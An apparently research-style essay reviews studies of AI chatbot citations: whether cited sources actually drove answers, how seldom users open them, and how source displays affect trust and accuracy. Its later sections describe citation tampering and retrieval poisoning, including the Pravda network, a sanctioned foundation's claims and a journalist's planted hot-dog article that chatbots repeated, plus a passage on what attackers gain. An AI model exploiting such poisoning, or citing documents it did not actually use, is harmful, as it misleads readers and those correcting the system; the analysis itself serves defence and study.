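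A high score still shows that the answer depended on the source. A low score is ambiguous, because the source may have been irrelevant, or another source or the model's memory may have made up for its removal. The removal test can therefore support a claim that a citation is faithful, but it cannot by itself show that a citation is unfaithful. Any software that uses such scores to check citations will have the same limitation.

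### Whether the reader needs faithfulness

A reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true doesn't need to know whether the cited source produced the answer. If a chatbot says that Spain has won four European championships and UEFA's page confirms it, the reader has good evidence for the claim, whether the chatbot read the page first or remembered the fact and found the page later. Historians often write down a date from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and the reference is still useful. Trinh and colleagues use an existing distinction between corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which identifies sources that helped to produce it. This reader needs only corroborative attribution. Based on Saxena and colleagues' figures, insisting on citations written along with the answer could leave the reader with fewer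 claims they can check.

This argument is sound where one page from a reliable source settles the matter. It is weaker for disputed claims, because a system that has already chosen its answer can search for support. Suppose a search finds a page supporting a health claim 95% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Finding such a page multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.2. The citation may be correct, but a reader who sees just the supporting page will probably overestimate how much it proves. A faithful citation doesn't fully remove this problem, since the retriever may also have selected pages on one side, but it does mean the documents could have changed the answer.

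Faithfulness matters much more to anyone trying to correct the system. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives an outdated drug dose and cites the hospital's own guideline, which contains the same dose. The staff correct the guideline and assume they have solved the problem. But if the chatbot recalled the dose from training, it may keep giving the old figure, perhaps with a citation to the corrected guideline. The guideline did support the original answer, but the citation led the staff to the wrong cause. An investigator trying to find out which document caused a wrong answer has the same problem, which is more serious if somebody planted that document.

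A correct citation is therefore enough for checking a claim if the reader can judge the source, but not for learning what steered the system. For that reason, Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Such a label would be accurate, but the model would have to detect when it was answering from memory, and the four largest models in *Cited but Unused* cited documents for at least 89% of the answers they gave from memory.

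## How often people open the sources they are shown

A correct citation can settle a claim for a reader who opens the source. In everyday web searches, people almost never open the sources cited in an AI answer, although many say they do.

### Browsing records

The clearest evidence of ordinary behaviour comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 US adults let an app log the web addresses they visited. The log contained 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of them produced an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview.

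They also clicked ordinary search results less often, on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one, and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% against 16%). The type of search might explain some of this, because Google summarises questions and long queries far more often than short ones, and a person who asks a question may want only a quick fact. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tested this explanation and found that the differences remained significant after controlling for key features of the query. Google disputes the conclusion and has long maintained that the summaries do not take clicks away from websites, as Thubron reports in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

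Pew could not see what was on people's screens, so a scraping service repeated their searches in mid-April, when some of the summaries may have changed. The service collected no more than three source links from each summary. Most summaries cited at least three sources, so the count leaves out clicks on a fourth or fifth link. But when the same link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary. The true rate in March 2025 could have been 2% or 3% rather than 1%, which would still be very low.

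### Survey answers

Surveys give much higher figures. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen an AI search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 24 said they clicked often, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over.

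These survey responses are hard to reconcile with Pew's tracking data, although the Reuters Institute describes the two as broadly in line. If everyone saw the same number of AI answers, the people who say "always" or "often" opened a source for one answer in four, and nobody else opened any, the overall rate would still be about 8%, eight times what Pew recorded.

The research company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in Britain for the Association of Online Publishers, a trade body whose members lose visitors when readers stop at the AI's answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Almost 40% of daily AI Mode users said they finished their search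 inside it, compared with about a quarter of monthly users. Reeves blames complacency, but people who rarely want to see sources may also be the ones who use AI Mode most often.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 4% of people surveyed across 27 countries and territories always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. But only 9% of those surveyed used chatbots for news at all. Among people who do, 42% always or often click through, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

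Much of the gap between Pew and the surveys arises because Pew counted visits, while the surveys counted people. Someone who sees forty AI answers in a week and opens two sources might truthfully say that they click "sometimes", even though they clicked on only 5% of their visits. Some of the rest of the gap is probably because people remember the times they looked something up more easily than the times they didn't, and most know that checking is the respectable answer. The Ipsos respondents were predicting what they would do, which is even easier to get wrong. Pew's figure is the better guide to how many AI answers get any scrutiny through their citations.

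### What a click can and cannot measure

People often click on sources for reasons other than checking. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to check, the distrustful should have clicked more. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use the links to find out more, but adds that those who click may come to trust the answers because the sources match. In its 2026 survey, the most common reason people gave for clicking through from chatbots was wanting more detail (51%). However, chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they wanted to verify the news.

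Scientists seem to behave similarly. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed logs from Asta, a set of AI tools that find papers and write research reports. The average click-through rate was 5.5% on reports that a language model had rated high quality and 3.8% on those it had rated poor. Suspicious readers would have clicked more on the poor ones. The researchers treat a click as a sign that the report succeeded.

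People can also check without clicking, and Pew's 1% would not include those checks. They may recognise the name of the source, read a preview that appears under the cursor, or open a new tab and search for themselves. Several people told the Reuters Institute that they compared AI answers with other sources, especially on health and politics.

Ouyang and Narechania had 12 undergraduates use the nine chat systems whose citation layouts they had compared, and recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked the references. They asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but did not mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at roughly 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with weaker references.

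These rates are low for people whose task was to judge accuracy. But 12 students are far too few to rank nine systems, and Ouyang and Narechania call the study preliminary. Cursor tracking is also only a rough measure of what someone has read.

### Who checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded the checks people made outside the chatbot as well. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to questions at random. One question asked which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Participants could follow working links in the answers, click a button below the chatbot to search Google for the question, or use any other website or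 chatbot. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. 82 participants opened at least one ordinary web page (anything other than a chatbot or an AI summary) for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and the other 54 did so for only some questions. Yet when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions. Some of them may have used other AI tools selectively, but the difference still suggests that people think they are more selective about what they check than they are.

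Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened a web page. The estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, the odds of checking a right answer could be anywhere from about a third lower to two-thirds higher than the odds of checking a wrong one, but a strong tendency to check wrong answers would have shown up. This is evidence against the idea that people open few links but choose the answers that need checking. The wrong answers were plausible, so readers had little basis for deciding which ones to check.

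Participants were more likely to open a web page when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but their sense of difficulty was a poor guide. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its answer whether it was right or wrong, so they did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. The stakes were only ten pence a question. People may well choose more carefully when the answer concerns their own medicine, as some told the Reuters Institute they do, but this experiment could not show it.

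Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking, and people who trusted them more were much less likely to open a web page. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of people's existing attitudes, but they measured trust after the six questions. People who looked things up would have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, and might have reported less trust for that reason. Both explanations could be true. Knowledge of AI terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did not predict who checked, although people who knew more of them did better when the chatbot was wrong.

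The chatbot's own links made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. This figure is a share of the pages people opened, whereas Pew's 1% is a share of the answers people saw. Participants did a great deal of checking but hardly any of it through the citations, partly because the search button offered a page of results with a single click. Still, a company that records very few clicks on its citations can't tell from that count whether many of its users are checking elsewhere or none are.

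Searching elsewhere has an advantage when someone may have planted the cited source, because the reader sees pages that the chatbot did not choose. In the experiment, however, the number of ordinary web pages people visited had no measurable relationship with their accuracy. This was partly because the researchers wrote most of the questions to exploit conflicts between online sources. They also took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a participant who searched could easily find a page that supported the chatbot's wrong answer. Nobody had planted those pages, but a successful campaign of planted sources would leave searchers in much the same position. People may also have opened more pages when they were struggling, which would hide some of the benefit of searching.

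Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting another AI tool, which was associated with higher accuracy, but their detailed results give weaker support for that advice. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more. The association was clear only when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, which is when a second opinion matters, the association was smaller and not statistically significant.

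People who check every question are probably less common than the 41% of participants who did so here. Most of those who started the survey gave up when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew that it was logging their browsing. They also had a search button and were offered a small payment for accuracy. The sharp division between people is more likely to hold elsewhere than the size of each group.

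### Whether a different layout changes behaviour

If checking sources is mostly a personal habit, a better display may not help much. *Seeing to Think?* tested this by randomly assigning 372 people to one of four source layouts. Each person used an AI assistant to research a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should allow clinical use of germline gene editing. They had to write at least 50 words, exchange at least four messages with the assistant and cite at least four different sources.

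All four layouts gave the same details about each source, namely its title, its web domain and a snippet of text. In the collapsible layout, people had to open a list to see them. In the hover layout, a card appeared when the cursor passed over a citation. The footer layout put every card at the end of the answer, and the sidebar kept each card next to the sentence that cited it. The averages per person were as follows:

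| Layout | Citations shown by the AI | Hovers over source cards | Reading sessions | Total reading time | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 26 | 5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
| Hover card | 26 | 6 | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| Footer | 26 | 26 | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | 27 | 33 | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

People hovered far more with the footer and sidebar layouts, though some of this may be accidental, since a cursor is bound to cross cards that are always on the screen. But they read most with the collapsible list, which made sources the hardest to see, and least with the hover cards. A preview may satisfy people who would otherwise have opened the source. *Seeing to Think?* suggests instead that deliberately expanding the list commits people to reading.

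Participants rarely opened a full source in any of the four layouts, with fewer than one click per exchange. Everyone had to cite at least four sources, but in three of the layouts the average person had fewer than three reading sessions. Many participants must have cited sources after seeing only a title and a snippet, and so passed on citations that neither they nor perhaps anyone else had checked. They were paid and in a hurry, and 61% stopped as soon as they had exchanged the four required messages, but students and office workers with a deadline may behave similarly.

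Layout had no significant effect on how much people trusted the assistant. The paper concludes that designers can make sources more prominent, or add some friction, without putting users off. That leaves companies with one less commercial excuse for hiding sources, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect on trust.

The sidebar also seemed to help people write better essays when the AI supplied many citations. A language model scored the essays on skills such as combining several sources. On that skill, sidebar users were estimated to score lower than collapsible-list users when the AI had shown fewer than about 22 citations, and higher when it had shown more. But the researchers did not control how many citations each person saw, and people who chatted longer would have seen more. The experiment also included no deliberately false answers or sources, so it cannot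 show whether any layout would help people catch them.

### What this means for an attacker

An attacker who gets a false answer in front of the public can expect few people to open its citation. Those who do may want more detail on a claim they already believe. If the results of Yazan and colleagues hold more widely, people will not check a plausible false answer much more often than a true one, and they will check it less often if the question looks easy enough for a chatbot to get right.

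In the Ipsos survey reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), more than 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI answer, compared with about 10% of those who completely distrusted the source. Of those with complete trust in the source, 32% said they would stop at the answer. An attacker therefore has a good reason to make an answer cite a respected newspaper, as the attack in *CiteShade* might allow. But almost half of the people who trusted a source said they would click at least one link. Anyone who followed a misdirected citation to the newspaper could find that the claim was not there, though the same check would not expose a planted source.

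People who habitually check sources can protect themselves, but unless they report the fake comparison of sleep remedies, the supplement company can still sell to everyone who didn't check. Few users send feedback. On Asta, whose users are doing research and might be expected to care about sources, fewer than 2% of reports received a thumbs up or thumbs down. The assistant's developer also can't tell from a thumbs down alone which source was false, or whether the reader simply disliked the answer. A popular answer may reach enough people for somebody to spot the deception, but most who do will leave without reporting it.

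## Whether source displays improve judgement or only raise trust

Most people don't open citations, but a citation may still change what they believe. Three experiments seem to disagree about whether that change is for the better. Kim and colleagues found that people rejected more wrong answers when they had sources. But Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust, and Li and Aral found that references did so even when they included a bad link.

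These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted how often people reached the right answer, while the other two teams asked people how much they trusted what they had read. A source display can improve judgement and raise unearned trust at the same time, and the first experiment contains signs of both. None of the three teams tested sources chosen to mislead readers.

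### Scoring people's answers

Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (about half does). Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta. The replies were either right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations once. The researchers asked participants not to search the web themselves and did not tell them how often Theta was right. They had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so intuition was unreliable.

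| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

When answers came without explanations, adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six, as a working check should. The six-point rise alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was. People who saw only Theta's answer were 11 points more likely to agree with a wrong answer than a right one. With sources, people were five points more likely to agree with a right one.

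Sources seem to have helped mainly by exposing conflicts, which 45 participants gave as a reason for overruling Theta. A conflict inside the reply had a similar effect. In its wrong answer about Brazil, Theta said "yes" and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share below half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. This comparison is rougher than the main one because only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers had not planned the contradictions.

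Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence by half a point, although 68% of answers were still wrong. Some of the rise was justified, since a person who has found the right figure on a reliable page should feel confident. But the sources probably also reassured some of the people who were still wrong, because if everyone who accepted the wrong answer had stayed at the no-source average of 4.92, the others would have had to average about 6.5 out of 7. Participants were less inclined to ask Theta a follow-up question about a wrong answer with sources (47%) than about one without (65%).

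The best display depends on how often the system is wrong. When Theta was wrong, people did best with sources alone (31.8% answered correctly). When it was right, they did best with sources and an explanation. On these figures, sources alone produce more correct answers overall only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. A company that has a reliable chatbot and wants the best average result would therefore include the explanation. But if an attacker makes the system answer a particular question wrongly, adding the explanation lowers the reader's chance of answering correctly by nearly nine percentage points, even with honest sources.

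### How much opening the sources helped

Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where Theta offered any, a far higher rate than in everyday searches. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked every time they could.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time. Those who had sources but left them closed managed 24.2%, and those who had no sources 19.5%. Participants clicked in 154 of the 616 cases with a wrong answer and sources, which is exactly a quarter, so the overall accuracy with sources was:

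0.25 × 37.0% + 0.75 × 24.2% = 27.4%

Sources therefore helped about eight more people in every hundred to overcome a wrong answer, while about 73 still got it wrong. Comparing each group with the 19.5% who succeeded without sources divides the gain as follows:

- Cases where people opened a source: 0.25 × (37.0 − 19.5) = 4.4 points
- Cases where they did not: 0.75 × (24.2 − 19.5) = 3.5 points

The researchers assigned the sources at random, so the total gain of 7.9 points is a causal estimate. The division of that gain is not causal because people chose whether to click. It assumes that those who clicked and those who didn't would have done equally well without sources.

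That assumption could be wrong in either direction. People may leave sources closed when they already know the answer. In the extreme case, those who didn't click would have scored 24.2% anyway, and those who did would have scored only about 5% without sources. Opening a source would then account for the whole gain, adding about 32 points each time. Or people who click may be more careful, and might have beaten 19.5% without any help. Opening a source would then add less than the simple comparison suggests.

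People took 2.1 minutes per question when they opened a source, 1.1 minutes when they left the sources closed, and about 1.0 minute when they had none. Nearly all the extra time went to questions where people opened a source, so if unopened sources helped at all, they did so without slowing people down much.

Even among people who opened a source when Theta was wrong, 63% still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate. Guessing at random between the two options would have produced an error rate of about 50%. Some people may have opened a page that didn't settle the question, or skimmed past the line that did.

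Kim and colleagues first ran a smaller study in which 16 people talked through their reasoning while using ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until a source showed the mistake. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT's answer was wrong, and in seven of those they had checked a source. They opened sources more often than people in the main experiment (64% against 26%), perhaps because a researcher was watching.

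### Asking people how much they trust an answer

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten of their own questions. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences and showed with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that Google found by searching for the text of the answer. Others saw citations to pages found for someone else's question, so an answer about the distance to the moon might have cited a page about growing tomatoes.

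Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation accounted for most of the increase, and the difference between one and five was not significant.

The evidence that random citations also raised trust is weaker than the abstract by Ding and colleagues suggests. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations added 0.39 points to the trust rating, and random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones. Random citations therefore added about 0.13 points, a third of the gain from relevant ones. Ding and colleagues do not report a direct test of whether this smaller gain differs from zero. The 0.39 and 0.27 estimates each have a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain could be due to chance. Their analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes the results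 look more certain than they are.

Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. An answer counted as checked if the participant moved the cursor over the citation number to see the web address, even without reading the page. This seems to have removed the benefit of a random citation. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, no better than answers with no citation, though the comparison rests on few cases.

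A reader can spot a page about the wrong subject by glancing at its web address, but participants did not look at the citations in nine in ten cited answers. Those who found a random citation showed no detectable loss of trust in later answers, although Ding and colleagues had expected one bad citation to make people warier of the chatbot in general.

Li and Aral studied more people, 4,927 in all, but only two groups are relevant here. One group of 785 saw answers from Google's AI search with references, and another of 814 saw the same answers without them. The questions covered nine topics, such as gun control, immigration and vaccines. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

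References raised this score by 0.09 points, about 1.5% of the scale's range. They also raised people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects are real but very small. Colouring uncertain passages had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.16 points.

To test invalid references, the researchers replaced one reference in an answer and left the others alone. On five topics the replacement was a broken link, and on two it was a working link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for a fall of about 0.05, roughly half of what the references had added. The experiment therefore shows that one bad link among several good ones reduces trust in an answer only a little, but it does not show that bad links have no effect.

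People who had references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made about one extra click for every three answers. At that rate, most people would never have opened the bad link.

Google's AI also made mistakes of its own. Its answer about fighting inflation included remedies for deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in that answer, but not in the answer about vaccines, which misstated the ages in the article it cited. References therefore do not reliably raise trust in flawed answers.

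Newer studies also find that the effect on trust depends on the circumstances. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers of different quality. Source attribution raised trust more than any other kind of explanation for factual or technical questions, but participants largely ignored it for subjective ones. Their trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested source and confidence displays on 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The displays slightly affected how people saw the chatbot at first, but had no effect once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever display came with them.

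That result is encouraging only where people find out the truth. Someone who buys a useless sleep remedy on a chatbot's advice may never learn that the cited comparison was fake, and so keep their first impression. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, and one took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A reader could easily take a row of citations the same way.

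### How the three results fit together

Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral scored participants' judgement. If most of the chatbot's answers were right, people who trusted them a little more may have become better calibrated. A rise in trust is harmful only if it makes people accept answers they would otherwise have rightly rejected. Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reported more trust in an AI system without relying on it more.

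Kim and colleagues could measure harm because they knew which answers were wrong, and on balance they found a benefit. Participants' ratings still rose, much as they did in the other two experiments. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants rated its justification 2.81 out of 7 without sources and 3.90 with them. Several wrote that the mere presence of sources made a reply more credible. Kim and colleagues might also have concluded that sources lend credibility to errors if they had asked only for ratings.

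Source displays therefore seem to make an answer look slightly better to nearly everyone, whether or not it is correct, and to give the few people who open the sources a chance to find a contradiction. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the second effect outweighed the first because the sources were mostly accurate and participants clicked on sources for a quarter of the wrong answers. Fewer clicks or less accurate sources would shrink the benefit.

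### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when people do look at the sources but find no contradiction. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first on their own. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They had to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer before giving their own final answer, so nobody could skip the sources.

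The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the sources.

The important comparison concerns how they reacted when CORA disagreed with them:

| Situation | A cited source seemed to support CORA | No cited source seemed to support CORA |
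|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to back CORA's mistake, but almost never did so when no source seemed to back it. They were specialists who had just examined the evidence, and most had at least four years of experience after their residency.

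The numbers in the second row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise whether a source appeared to support CORA's answer. A plausible mistake may both persuade a physician and make a passage look supportive, in which case the source did not cause the change of mind. The physicians may also have judged a source more favourably because they had already accepted CORA's answer, although the researchers told them to keep the two judgements separate.

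It was still sensible to treat support as a good sign. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But support is a good sign only while supporting sources appear more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Someone who can place a supporting source beside a chosen wrong answer can mislead a reader who relies on this sign.

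### What would be left if the sources were misleading

To get sources for the wrong answers in their experiment, Kim and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why each wrong answer was correct. It still returned real and mostly accurate pages, probably because few people have a reason to publish false figures about the population of Brazil. On a question where someone does have a reason to publish false claims, such as which supplement works best, the same request might return plenty of pages supporting the wrong answer.

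Tampering could change the eight-point gain. If an attacker misdirects a citation, part of the benefit of clicking might survive, because the linked page doesn't contain the claim. If the attacker plants a source, people who click would find agreement where Kim and colleagues' participants often found a conflict.

The next table applies simple assumptions about planted sources to Kim and colleagues' figures. It keeps the share of people who click at a quarter and the accuracy of those who don't at 24.2%.

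| Effect of opening the source | Correct answers when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|
| As Kim and colleagues measured it, with honest sources | 27.4% |
| Clicking no longer helps, and those who click do as well as people without sources (19.5%) | 23.0% |
| The source convinces everyone who opens it | 18.2% |
| No sources shown at all (measured) | 19.5% |

In the second row, more than half of the gain disappears. In the third, people do slightly worse than they would without the display. Both rows may be too optimistic, because they include the whole 3.5-point gain among people who left the sources closed. Nobody knows what produced that gain, or whether it would hold with different sources. If it came from clues in the web addresses, for example, an attacker with a convincing address could remove it too.

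These are calculations from assumptions. Kim and colleagues did not measure how people respond to tampered sources, and neither did the other two studies. Ding and colleagues used random citations that were easy to recognise as irrelevant, and Li and Aral's bad links were mostly dead. Neither resembles a page that someone has written to agree with a false answer.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that its 205 participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones. But any citations were part of the explanation's text, and the study did not test whether people could expose them by opening a source.

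A direct test would give people wrong answers and randomly vary whether the cited page contradicts, omits or repeats the answer's claim. Researchers would also require a random subset of participants to open the page, so that they could measure the effect of reading it even though careful people are more likely to open it by choice. They would need to score the accuracy of participants' own answers as well as their trust, because a reader who has checked an answer and one who has only seen its citation could give the same trust rating.

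## Deliberate tampering with the sources an AI answer cites

Opening a citation can expose a false answer only if the cited page contradicts the answer or fails to support it, and some attackers can make the page support it. The American non-profit MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes an entry on manipulated citations. The July 2026 release lists three variants: the wrong citation, a made-up citation, and the right citation to data that the adversary provided. *CiteShade* attributes a further variant, authority bias, to the entry, but MITRE's text does not contain it.

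MITRE's list also has no variant for omitting a relevant source. This may be because the entry covers ways of making an answer look trustworthy, and an omitted source adds nothing to what the reader sees. But leaving out the one page that contradicts an answer can mislead a reader just as badly.

| Kind of tampering | What a diligent reader finds | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | An error page, or no document with that title | Opening the link |
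| A real source that does not support the claim | A genuine document without the claim | Reading the document closely |
| A planted source, cited accurately | The same claim as in the answer | Finding out who wrote the document, or finding better evidence elsewhere |
| A relevant source left out | Nothing to click | Searching independently |

An invented source is the easiest to catch, but an attacker can make it real. MITRE's *Publish Hallucinated Entities* describes attackers who create the website or company that a model made up. A reader who follows the link then reaches a working page that the attacker controls.

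A misdirected citation takes more effort to catch because the link leads to a real document. In September 2026, *CiteShade* demonstrated an attack of this kind that makes a wrong answer cite a trusted source that does not support it.

If an attacker planted the cited source, a reader who checks the answer against it will find the error supported. An attacker can also write the document to target a single question, according to MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*.

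### Planted sources that chatbots have cited

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow, is one of the best-documented cases. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots rather than human readers. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on the network's stories, they repeated the false claim in 33.5% of responses, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly, the news site Nukta reported. Some did so while debunking the story, so a count of citations alone would overstate the harm.

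Chatbots did better in a July 2026 experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each story and asked six chatbots all 30. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. The questions differed from those used in 2025, so the two results give only a rough idea of progress.

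The chatbots also challenged false stories more often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Yet they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. The chatbots' advantage therefore seems to come from how they treated dubious sources rather than from avoiding them.

The AI summaries above search results failed to challenge false stories more often than the ordinary results did. Google's summaries still debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Microsoft told NPR that it encourages users "to review sources for accuracy", which leaves the checking to readers. It also stopped showing summaries for the failed questions that NPR had sent it. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. That rarity protects readers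 less when an attacker can choose the question.

Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and asked five models about them in English, French and German. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. One claim was that President Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining was draining Ukraine's power grid. Mistral Small 3.2, a French model, supported this claim and cited an alleged months-long investigation by the foundation.

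All five models cited the foundation favourably. They endorsed its claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate in 16.6% of responses, and rejected or debunked them in some way in 52%. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without disclosing that the material came from a sanctioned group.

OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a model it had since retired and had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company has a team working to detect foreign influence operations. Google and xAI had not responded before publication. The objections are fair. The percentages do not describe what ChatGPT users see today, but are still relevant to companies that build their own products on small, cheap models.

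flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post, accepts that chatbots play along with leading questions about one time in six, but rejects the claim that Russia deliberately rigged the websites for AI. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, who led the Demos research, bases that claim largely on how the foundation configured its pages. Intent matters for attributing an attack to a government. It makes little difference to a reader, who sees the same citation whether the author had chatbots or people in mind.

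Chatbots also cite a good deal of propaganda that was probably written for human readers. In 2025, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Almost a fifth of the responses cited sources that the researchers attributed to the Russian state, according to ISD's summary, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports that the rate was 28.5% for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, but 10% or less for questions about war crimes or refugees. The researchers saw more such citations where reliable information was scarce. According to the Odessa Journal, OpenAI said that part of the problem came from internet search results rather than manipulation of its model.

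NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, but the same shortage could also explain the difference. If few reliable pages existed on those subjects, Claude would have had more propaganda to cite and less evidence to correct it with.

One person can also plant a source. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented article on his personal website that ranked him as the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. This took him 20 minutes, according to the title of his report's newspaper reprint, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI - and it only took 20 minutes*. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the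 claim, but Claude was not.

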